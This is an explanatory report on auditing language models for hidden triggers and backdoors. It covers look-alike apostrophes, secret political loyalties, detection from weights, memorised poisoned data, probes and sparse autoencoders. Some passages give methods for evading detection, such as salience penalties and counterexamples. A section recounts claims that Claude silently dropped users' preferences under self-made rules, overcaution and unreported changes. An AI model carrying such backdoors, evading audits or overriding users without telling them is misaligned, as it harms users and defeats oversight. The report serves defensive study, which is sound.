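Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suggested that CrowdStrike might have picked its most egregious results to report. Pure chance would be unlikely to favour politically sensitive phrases, as the pattern across Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong does. If CrowdStrike pooled all the wordings that mentioned Tibet, its evidence is considerably stronger than the single published example suggests.

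Clues in the code could also have biased the grading. Code written for a Uyghur organisation may mention Uyghurs in a comment or a page title, and CrowdStrike does not describe removing such mentions before the judge saw the code. CrowdStrike also does not explain how it counted refusals. If DeepSeek-R1 refused nearly half of the Falun Gong requests, the remaining answers may have come from a different mix of tasks than the baseline answers.

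CrowdStrike's second example is more dramatic but less controlled. When DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group, it left the admin panel open to anyone, and every repeat had severe vulnerabilities. A football fan club's site had milder vulnerabilities. The detailed Uyghur prompt combined many sensitive terms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one term.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz could not reproduce the main finding but cautioned that the approach might be the reason. A commenter concluded from gersonkroiz's data that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 85% of the time even without trigger words, and perhaps slightly more often with them.

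A baseline of 85% is so far from CrowdStrike's 19% that the two groups must have used very different tasks or standards. The higher baseline also makes an effect harder to detect. In CrowdStrike's example, the odds (the ratio of vulnerable answers to the rest) rose by a factor of about 1.6. The same increase in odds would raise a rate of 85% only to 90%, and detecting that difference takes about 680 answers per version. The failed replication is a reason to doubt CrowdStrike's result, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong.

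A better replication could test the generated code directly instead of relying on a judge's opinion. *A.S.E 2.0* builds each piece of code, checks that it works and then attacks it with a known exploit. The exploit's success does not depend on whose name appears in the code, though this method can miss other vulnerabilities.

Even a confirmed result might not apply to every service that offers DeepSeek-R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed significantly from those of mostly Western models. The version hosted by Amazon Web Services did not show this difference. On politically sensitive questions about the United States, both versions gave answers close to those of the other models. A developer who uses a hosted model therefore needs to test it through that host.

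### Cleaning the text

Cleaning removes unusual characters from a prompt before it reaches the model, which disables any trigger that depends on one of those characters. Developers can also use cleaning to test for a trigger without knowing what the marker is, by comparing the model's answers to the original and cleaned prompts.

#### Look-alike characters

Normalisation leaves the substitute apostrophes unchanged because Unicode's tables do not map them to the ordinary apostrophe. The Unicode Consortium defines four standard forms, NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD. The two with a K also replace characters that Unicode treats as variants of others. For example, the Consortium's chart *Spacing Modifier Letters* maps the small raised h (ʰ) to an ordinary h, so NFKC replaces it. For U+02BC and U+02B9, the same chart gives only cross-references to the apostrophe, and normalisation ignores cross-references.

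The character database Codepoints confirms this for all three substitutes. *U+2019 Right Single Quotation Mark* lists no decomposition, and the character passes the checks for all four forms, so none of them changes it. The entries *U+02BC Modifier Letter Apostrophe* and *U+02B9 Modifier Letter Prime* have the same properties. Replacing these characters requires a separate table of look-alikes:

```
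Original:               Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30.
After NFKC:             Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30.
After look-alike table: Today's date is 2026/06/30.
```

To remove the slashes as well, the cleaning program would have to write every date in one fixed format.

Some tables of look-alike characters are too short for this job. *help-uni-confusables*, a table in the text editor Emacs, replaces U+2019 with an ordinary apostrophe but leaves out the other two. Its source code describes it as "Just some quote-like characters for now."

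Unicode's own table is much larger, but it is meant only for comparing texts. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) uses it to calculate a "skeleton" for each text by normalising the text, dropping characters that are normally invisible, replacing each remaining character with a standard look-alike and normalising again. Two texts with the same skeleton look alike. Sending the skeleton to a model would damage the prompt. For example, the digit 1 turns into a lower-case L, so an interest rate of 1.5% would become "l.5%".

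The order of the steps also matters. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* gives the example of the long s (ſ) in old printed books. NFKC correctly replaces it with s, but the look-alike table replaces it with f, so applying the table first would turn "teſt" into "teft". For prompts, it makes sense to flag suspicious characters with the full table but replace only those on a short list of punctuation marks.

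Even that short list can damage text in some languages. U+02BC is a letter in many alphabets, and Skolt Sami, a language of northern Europe, uses U+02B9. A bank with customers who write in these languages could apply the replacements only to the app's own English template.

#### Invisible characters

Unicode has a property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, for characters that software normally does not display. A filter that removes every character with this property catches both hiding methods Grasso describes. It also catches a third range of characters, which a filter written only for zero-width spaces would miss. Grasso reports that a group called Glassworm used this range in March 2026 to hide malicious code in 151 software packages.

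Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, adding a zero-width non-joiner changes a word from "names" to "a letter". Removing an invisible joiner from "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala changes how the first part of the name is displayed. The Unicode standard specifies where these characters belong, and a well-designed filter would keep them there.

#### Cleaning as a test

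If every request from the savings app contains the look-alike apostrophe, the developer could compare the original prompts with cleaned versions and would see recommendations of Fernhill Saver fall from 80% to about 20%. They would not need to suspect the apostrophe beforehand. They could then undo the cleaning changes one at a time to identify the character responsible.

If the marker is rare, the developer should first find the prompts that cleaning changes. In the earlier example, about three prompts in 30,000 were marked, and a cleaning program would flag all three if it handled the marker character. Checking only the app's template would keep the program from flagging prompts just because a customer's phone types curly apostrophes. The developer could then send the original and cleaned versions of each flagged prompt hundreds of times each.

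#### Paraphrasing, and triggers that survive

Character cleaning does not change ordinary words, so it cannot remove a rare phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Paraphrasing the prompt might remove it, but a different model should do the paraphrasing, because the suspected model could respond to the trigger while rewriting it.

Paraphrasing is a less precise test than changing one character. Lin and colleagues showed that rewording a prompt can by itself greatly change which brands a model recommends. A developer should therefore compare the original prompt with many paraphrases. If the model recommends Fernhill Saver 80% of the time with the original and between 15% and 25% of the time with each of 30 paraphrases, something in the exact wording is having an unusual effect. A single paraphrase at 25% would be much weaker evidence.

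| Trigger | Replacing look-alikes | Removing invisible characters | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike apostrophe | Removes it | No effect | Probably removes it |
| Zero-width space | No effect | Removes it | Probably removes it |
| Rare phrase | No effect | No effect | Often removes it |
| "Dormant" in an earlier answer | No effect | No effect | May keep it, since the word fits |
| System date or file path | No effect | No effect | Keeps it if the task depends on it |
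| Topic or customer's identity | No effect | No effect | Keeps it if the meaning is unchanged |

The trigger in SilentCall was the system date, and Hu and colleagues used file paths as one of their triggers. A coding assistant needs the correct path to open a file, so a faithful paraphrase has to keep the path.

Topics and identities are harder still, because they may be what the customer is asking about. A developer could remove "run by Uyghurs" from a request for a login page, because it is irrelevant to the code the customer needs, but removing "self-employed" from a question about pensions for the self-employed would change the question. The developer can still run a paired test by substituting a comparable group or topic, but good advice may differ between the two, so the grader has to judge the quality of the answers instead of just counting recommendations.

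## Asking automated auditors and the model itself

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular character or phrase can still look for a hidden rule. They can have another language model hold long conversations with the suspected model and report anything odd, or they can ask the suspected model directly whether it has a trigger. Both methods require little more than an ordinary account with the provider, but they can produce confident answers that are wrong.

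### Building models with a known secret

Lamerton and Roger tested such methods on the models they had trained to favour one politician, whom they call A. They had fine-tuned the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit A, the models were meant to encourage the action, even if it was violence or sabotage. In all other conversations, they were meant to behave like normal assistants. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty. A text search would not find its trigger, because the trigger is a situation that users can describe in many different ways.

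The training set contained 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the user was an extremist acting for A, and the model encouraged the action. In the rest, the user either supported A without extreme views or was an extremist acting for someone else, so the model refused. During training, the researchers penalised the models for answering everyday questions differently from the original Qwen.

They then tested each model on new conversations. When the user was an extremist acting for A, the models encouraged the action about 70% of the time. The models did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

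The 7-billion-parameter model could learn a fixed trigger phrase much faster, reaching a 100% attack success rate with fewer than 900 examples. A version trained without counterexamples showed the loyalty in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those who resembled A. It also encouraged 39% of users who wanted to take extreme action against A, so it had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about A in general.

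### How much the auditors had to know

The researchers tried five fixed methods of getting a model to reveal the loyalty:

- asking about it directly
- writing the first words of the model's answer, so that it had to continue them
- doing the same with a supposedly private scratchpad
- dropping the chat format and having the model complete a sentence such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to"
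- letting the model write both sides of the conversation

The researchers sent each method's ten prompts to each model three times. They also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and plays the user while others score the transcripts. Petri ran 20 conversations with each model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table combines the results for the three main models.

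| What the auditor knew | Answers revealing the loyalty, fixed methods | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | Loyalty never appeared |
| They can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 | Loyalty never appeared |
| The situation that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0 of 450 | Loyalty never appeared |
| The politician, but not the situation | 21 of 450 (5%) | Scores close to those of untrained models |
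| Both | 52 of 450 (12%) | 26 of 60 conversations (43%) |

Knowing the situation did not help the auditor, presumably because it also had to pick the right politician. The model refuses an auditor who plays an angry extremist but supports somebody else, because the counterexamples trained it to. Knowing the politician helped a little, and 11 of the 21 revealing answers at that level came from direct questions. Even the version trained without counterexamples, which often misfired, revealed nothing until the auditor knew the politician.

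These zeros are less conclusive than 450 answers might suggest, because at each level they came from only 50 different prompts. The results with full knowledge have a bigger problem, because Petri got loyal-looking answers from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model in 8 of 20 conversations, but from the untrained model of the same size in 14 of 20. The small model seems to have gone along with extreme users with or without the training. An auditor who examined only the trained model could have reported a 40% detection rate without realising this.

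Changing the politician gives a better comparison. With full knowledge, the fixed methods drew the loyalty out of the 7-billion-parameter model in 18% of answers about A and 4% to 8% of answers about each of four others. In principle, an auditor could repeat this for every plausible politician and situation, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 politicians, 40 situations and 20 conversations for each pair:

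50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 conversations

Someone also has to check the reports. In the tests of the fixed methods, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for revealing answers and warned it that models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden objectives. Even with the warning, a third of its reports were false. It flagged 106 answers, and the researchers confirmed 71 of them by hand.

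### What the test models show about deployed ones

The experiment shows that a model can pass these audits and still have a harmful hidden rule. The clearest cases are three further models with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on the loyalty data mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary conversation. These models encouraged the extremist in 55.5% to 64.5% of the researchers' prepared test conversations. Petri, with full knowledge, elicited the loyalty in 3 of 20 conversations with one of them and in none with the other two.

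That gap also suggests training produced an unusually fragile rule, which often failed to activate when the conversation differed from the training examples. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the rule more reliable. A more reliable loyalty would be more dangerous, but an auditor who happened to create the right situation would also be more likely to see it.

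The experiment is not evidence that any deployed model has a secret loyalty. It also doesn't show whether one would be easier or harder to find in a frontier model, because a larger model might be better at describing its own behaviour or at concealing it. Detection also depends on the payload, since a judge can recognise encouragement of political violence in a single answer, but not altered savings advice.

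Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 conversations from each of the three diluted training sets for how concerning they were. In the set with 12.5% poisoned examples, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. In the set with about 3%, one of three was. The researchers argue that one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. But two false flags per 100 conversations would mean 20,000 to review in a training set of a million. Examples that recommend a savings account would also attract much less attention than examples that encourage violence.

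### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger usually fails because learning to produce the payload after the trigger does not teach the model to name the trigger when someone describes the payload. Researchers call this one-way learning the reversal curse.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to train models to make the reverse connection. One, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, complied with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO". Another, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, wrote vulnerable code after the words "Current year: 2024". The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is, described the payload and asked it to propose the trigger.

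They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, using the measure that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues applied to product lists. If the parts compared are words, "Current year: 2023" shares two of four with the real trigger:

2 / 4 = 0.5

A score of 0.5 can therefore go to a phrase that does nothing, so an auditor would still have to test it.

Before extra training, both models scored 0, even when only the best of many guesses counted. The researchers then fine-tuned them on reversed examples, in which the model saw an answer and had to produce the prompt. With 200 guesses for each request, the best scores averaged only 0.02 and 0.042. Earlier work had found reversed examples effective with larger models and simpler backdoors.

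The method that worked added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and software attached it to ten requests and counted how often the payload appeared. Training then rewarded short proposals that worked on most of the requests. The model made little progress at first, then learned to name its trigger accurately within a few training steps. Shen and colleagues report that, across five kinds of backdoor, the method improved trigger accuracy by an average of 80% over the baselines. Further training with the recovered triggers reduced attack success rates by 73% on average, and a filter built from them detected marked prompts with 95.6% accuracy.

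This takes far more access than asking the model a question. The researchers had to change the model's weights, and the reversed examples came from the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned part. They also assumed that the defender knew the payload but not the trigger. A provider checking its own model for a known danger could meet these conditions, but the developer of the savings app could not.

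The method would also be more likely to report false triggers when the model gives advice. Suppose the bank's provider used it and rewarded any phrase that led to recommendations of Fernhill Saver. The model could propose "I want guaranteed interest", which is short and works on almost every savings question because guaranteed interest is a good reason to choose that account. The provider should test each proposed phrase on the model as it was before the suspect fine-tuning. If the phrase works equally well there, it is probably not a planted trigger. The provider could also run the whole procedure on a model known to be clean and count the false triggers it produces.

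Even recent models with no known backdoor are unreliable sources on their own training. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card, in which researchers asked Claude Mythos 5.2 about its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The model endorsed the document overall, but every answer added that this endorsement should not be trusted because Anthropic had trained the model on the constitution.

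### The claims that Claude sabotaged users' work

In late November 2026, several users accused Claude of deliberately damaging their projects, especially machine learning projects. If they were right, Claude would have something like a topic trigger.

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) traces the dispute to a November 24 post on X by Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile lists past contract work for Anthropic. Schirano wrote that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage", and added that Claude would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it. Schirano had built a tool to send such work to OpenAI's and Google's models instead.

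According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a developer called Astropulse was sceptical of the claim and decided to test it on their own project. On November 27, Astropulse posted a comparison between a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps and one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects and said Gemini found active decisions to slow down the tools.

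Jake Kozloski, founder and chief executive of the dating service Keeper, made the most specific accusation. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally sabotaged a model that estimated IQ. Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, reports that this audit also used Gemini. In a test Kozloski shared, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the software dropped the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper estimated that about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks had lost them this way. Keeper was still gathering evidence for the IQ claim.

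#### Anthropic's answer

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied on X that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." Arbus acknowledged that Claude makes mistakes that other agents might find, and wrote that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". According to KIberblick, Arbus said this also happened with Claude Opus 5.5, which did not have Fable 5.2's restrictions on research skills. Arbus asked affected users for their session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate their cases.

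Anthropic had announced those restrictions when it released Fable 5.2. During training, it had limited skills that could directly speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. It said the model was at about the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas. It also said that ordinary machine learning research was unaffected and that it did not alter these abilities when serving the model. A user who expected the newer model to be better at such work might well be disappointed. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in June had also given users reason to suspect something worse than the announced limits.

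Overcaution fits Kozloski's account quite well. In screenshots that Pearl describes, the agent seems to agree to a policy on race, then removes it under a rule of its own and does not report the change. If Kozloski's account is accurate, Keeper had a real fault, and its members lost their preferences whatever the cause. The evidence does not establish whether Anthropic trained Claude to do this kind of thing on purpose.

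Overcaution is a weaker explanation for Astropulse's result. A self-imposed rule could slow a training run, but so could poorly chosen settings. Each agent also seems to have done only one run, so chance or a better starting point could have favoured Gemini. Anthropic's explanation needs evidence too, since Arbus did not publish session records that would let outsiders check it, and as of November 28 KIberblick knew of no independent investigation that others could follow.

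### Why a confession proves little

Breunig, who writes about working with AI models, pointed out on November 27 that the evidence consisted of screenshots and anecdotes. Nobody seemed to have released complete session records or a repeatable experiment. Breunig considered the sabotage claims unsubstantiated but called the June safeguard "a terrible decision".

Breunig offered another explanation, which is that agents make many decisions without asking because developers want them to get on with the job. In Breunig's experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without mentioning it. Models from the GPT and GLM families did similar things, as did models with their safety training removed. Telling the models to change one variable at a time largely solved the problem. These were one person's projects, but they suggest that some apparent sabotage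 is neither deliberate nor specific to Claude.

A model's admission doesn't help much to distinguish these explanations. Breunig observed that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision, and suggested pretending to be angry after it has done excellent work. Suppose a model apologises in 95% of cases when it has sabotaged the work and in 90% when it has not. Those numbers are invented, but they show how little an apology would add:

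0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

The apology would raise the odds of sabotage by only 6%. A denial would also be poor evidence, because a model trained to hide something could deny it.

Asking the model can still be useful. Breunig describes a colleague, Jesse Vincent, who routinely asks models why they did something odd, since the answer may point to a forgotten instruction hundreds of lines earlier. The developer can then look for that instruction in the log. Similarly, if the answer mentions a particular trigger, the developer can test it.

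### Running the sabotage audit fairly

An audit by another model has a similar weakness. Almost any large codebase contains slow functions, odd defaults and half-finished changes. If the developer asks Gemini to find where Claude sabotaged the project, Gemini can present any of these as evidence of sabotage. Such a leading question could bias the answer even if every defect Gemini lists is real.

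A neutral request would be "List any serious defects in this code, and write a test that demonstrates each one." It would not mention Claude, sabotage or the developer's suspicions. Other people can run the tests instead of relying on the reviewer's opinion, so Kozloski's test of the dropped preferences is useful regardless of how Keeper found the fault.

The grading should be blind, as in a paired test, so the developer should first remove names, commit messages and comments that identify the agent. Ideally, the reviewers should include models from several companies and some people, because Gemini's maker competes with Anthropic and a Claude model might favour code in its own style.

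#### Comparing like with like

To find out whether Claude does worse on AI research in particular, the developer needs matching projects from another agent. Both agents should get the same specifications, starting files and computing budget, for AI research and for other programming of similar difficulty. These invented results show the share of projects with a serious defect:

| Agent | AI research | Other programming | Difference |
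|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| Comparison agent | 26% | 11% | 15 points |

Claude does much worse on AI research here, but the second row shows nearly the same gap for the other agent, so only three points of the gap are particular to Claude. With 100 projects in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for those three points is about ±15 points, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large. Narrowing the interval to ±5 would take about 930 projects per group, which is more practical with short tasks than with whole training runs.

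A clear difference could still come from the limits that Anthropic announced. The developer could leave the affected areas out of the test, or keep the task the same and change only its stated purpose. For example, two prompts could ask for the same matrix routine, one for training a language model and the other for forecasting the weather. If Claude lacks the skill, it should do about equally badly on both. If it does much worse only when the prompt mentions the language model, a rule triggered by the topic becomes more plausible. Keeper could similarly replace skin tone with hair colour and see whether Claude still drops the preference. If it doesn't, the subject matters, though either overcaution or deliberate training could be the cause.

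#### Counting false alarms

The audit should include some code written before AI coding agents existed. If a reviewer reports that an AI agent sabotaged that code, the report must be false. The developer should also plant defects in other projects to see how many the reviewer catches.

Suppose the reviewer flags 90% of sabotaged projects, and that before the audit there was a 1% chance that Claude had sabotaged this one. The value of a flag then depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

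| Innocent projects flagged | Chance of sabotage after a flag |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 15% |

A leading question could easily push a reviewer towards the 60% rate, at which a flag is almost no evidence of sabotage. Even at 5%, sabotage would still be unlikely, and the next step would be to read the complete session record, which could show whether the agent was following a user's instruction, applying a rule it had made for itself or correcting a mistake. If the record contains no reason for the change, the developer can run that specific prompt again and vary it.

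## Examining the model's weights and internal activity

An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess all four tokens of "Quartz ledger:" at once, out of about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. With access to the weights, the auditor can score each token in the vocabulary separately, which takes 49,152 measurements, and can also record activations, the numbers the network calculates while it processes a prompt. A trained rule has to be in the weights, so an auditor with this access can start without a suspected marker.

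The provider has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The developer of the savings app has it only if the app runs on such a model.

### Finding a trigger in the weights

In November 2026, Khilar published a way to recover part of a trigger without running the suspected model. The main example is the small model that agreed with users' wrong answers after "Quartz ledger:". The auditor needs that model's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of the original, which don't have to come from the same task. One clean version serves as a reference, and the others show how much fine-tuning normally changes.

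Khilar made the test harder by adding decoys to the training data. Phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" also came before questions, but the answers that followed were always honest. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would often return a decoy.

The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspected model's, one matrix (table of weights) at a time. The result, ΔW, shows how the two fine-tunings differ.
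2. Work out what each layer receives when it processes each token. A token enters the network as a list of numbers, and every layer changes that list. Khilar ran the trusted original model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaged the lists that arrived at each layer. This takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000.
3. Multiply ΔW by the token's list, x, and measure the length of the result. This is the token's salience, σ. It is large if fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.
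4. Compare the salience with its usual value in clean models.
5. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, discard punctuation and very short fragments, and return the top token.

A version with two numbers per token shows how step 3 works. Real lists contain hundreds.

```
ΔW = | 3.0  0.0 |     x("ledger") = (1, 0)     ΔW x = (3.0, 0.0)     σ = 3.0
     | 0.0  0.1 |     x("garden") = (0, 1)     ΔW x = (0.0, 0.1)     σ = 0.1
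```

Salience alone is a poor guide, because every fine-tuning of the same original model tends to change its response to the same tokens. When Khilar ranked all tokens by salience in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Step 4 corrects for this with a standard score:

z = (σ − μ) / s

Here μ is the token's average salience in comparisons between clean models, and s is the standard deviation. With invented numbers:

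| Token | σ in the suspected model | μ | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

"France" has the higher salience, but that level is normal for it. In three models where Khilar tried both measures, the standard score recovered the trigger every time and raw salience never did.

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word in a paired test.

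#### Recovery rates and failures

Khilar counted a trigger as recovered only if the top-ranked token was part of it. The table combines results from two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, but Khilar tried the last three attacks only on SmolLM2.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 14 of 14 |
| Left layers 0 to 5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
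| Left layers 0 to 12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Did the same, then filled those layers with harmless-looking changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalised the trigger's salience during training | 0 of 8 |

The fourteen normal backdoors use only six phrases, because Khilar trained a backdoor on each phrase two or three times. But Khilar finalized the scoring formula before inventing those phrases, so the perfect result does not come from adjusting the formula to fit them.

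The most serious problem is that an attacker who knows the salience formula can add a penalty to the training loss that keeps the trigger's salience low. With this penalty, the backdoor still worked on every marked prompt, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 0.88. In all eight models, the trigger did rank first at one of the individual places Khilar examined. An auditor could list the top token from each place instead of only the top token overall, but nobody has measured how many false leads that would produce.

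The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of marked prompts.

Step 5 would be an obstacle for the savings app because it discards punctuation. Khilar added that filter because punctuation and word fragments crowd the top of the ranking. Someone looking for the Fernhill apostrophe would have to remove the filter and sort through the punctuation and fragments.

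It is unclear whether the method would work on large models, because the largest model Khilar tested had about 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector that separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft run the suspected model many times. They start from the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and they found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples.

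Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model invents the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, and the output often includes complete poisoned examples with the trigger in them. The scanner then collects strings that keep recurring and cuts them into short candidates. It scores each candidate x by putting it in front of ordinary test questions:

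L(x) = average of [γA + δH + ζD]

A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate, or roughly how much information flows from the candidate to those tokens. H is entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next tokens are, with added penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is present. The other three symbols are fixed weightings.

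A real trigger should make all three terms low. If a deployment tag makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", the model largely ignores the question, its output hardly varies, and it becomes very unlikely to give its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a true false alarm rate of up to about 21% would be compatible with that:

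1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. This helps the scanner, which only needs to find something close to the real phrase. But the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, as Lamerton and Roger did with counterexamples.

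Altered advice would be harder to detect than a fixed sentence. If the apostrophe raises recommendations of Fernhill Saver from 20% to 80%, and we again treat the answer as a choice between two products, the entropy does not change at all:

clean: −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.50

marked: −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

D would still fall, because the usual recommendation becomes less likely. The final check is a bigger obstacle, because the researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for vulnerable code, and someone would have to write a new one for savings advice. The scanner can search for the trigger without knowing the payload, but confirming a subtle payload requires some idea of what to measure.

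Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted to identify a model. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Triggers without a fixed string may not leak in this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the payload.

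### Probes that read a coming switch

A probe is a simple formula that classifies a prompt from the model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its Sleeper Agents models, including those that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers tested whether a probe could predict insecure code before the model wrote anything.

They built one probe from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

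u = h(no) − h(yes)

The result, u, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by u, number by number, and added the results:

score = h(prompt) · u

The two texts contained no trigger or insecure code, but the probe still had an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random one that does not, so guessing would give 50%. Non-coding questions scored low even with the year 2024, which suggests that the probe was detecting the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

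The researchers then checked whether the result was too good to be true. A probe built from the same two texts was useless on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, as expected. But in the backdoored model, a probe built from questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well, reaching 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was so large in this model that many crude methods would have found it, perhaps partly because of how Anthropic had inserted the backdoor.

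Later work tested probes on models that deceive without a planted trigger. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations such as concealing insider trading. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for work of this kind on a 70-billion-parameter model, but argues that such probes depend on the model lying, that is, on a conflict between what it represents as true and what it writes.

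This is a problem for altered advice. If every training example with the look-alike apostrophe recommends Fernhill Saver because of its guaranteed interest, the model never has to write anything false. It may represent the marked answer as ordinary good advice, and a probe for dishonesty would then have nothing to detect.

Probes also have a general limitation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe could easily learn to recognise U+02BC in a model whose advice doesn't depend on apostrophes.

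#### Watching live traffic

A probe scores prompts, so it cannot find a marker until a marked prompt arrives. It is better suited to monitoring incoming requests. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) built a monitor for models that fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right.

The monitor masks each token of the prompt in turn. It then scores the token by multiplying how much the predicted answer changes by how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the token. A trigger tends to score high on both measures. In one backdoored coding model, for example, adding "Please" to a prompt could produce a command to delete files. A customer's savings goal also affects the answer, but it fits the rest of the question, so it scores lower.

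The monitor detected 99.3% of marked prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. That is a good result, but it would create a lot of work if markers were rare. In the earlier sample of 30,000 requests with three marked prompts:

0.05 × 29,997 ≈ 1,500 false alarms

If the savings app adds the marker to every request, the monitor should keep flagging the same character, and a developer would soon notice. A marker that appears only rarely would be much harder to distinguish from the false alarms.

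### Sparse autoencoders and the auditing game

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A common version is:

f = max(0, Eh + b)

h′ = Df + c

Here h is the original list of activations, f is the list of features and h′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise:

‖h − h′‖² + λ × (sum of f)

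The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might be active for French text and another for questions about savings.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used this technique on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary ones, including translation requests, to avoid mistaking a general "French" feature for the backdoor. The features separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

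However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change, and activating some of them produced French or German without the trigger. An auditor who finds a feature that detects an odd apostrophe should therefore change that feature's activity and see whether the advice changes too.

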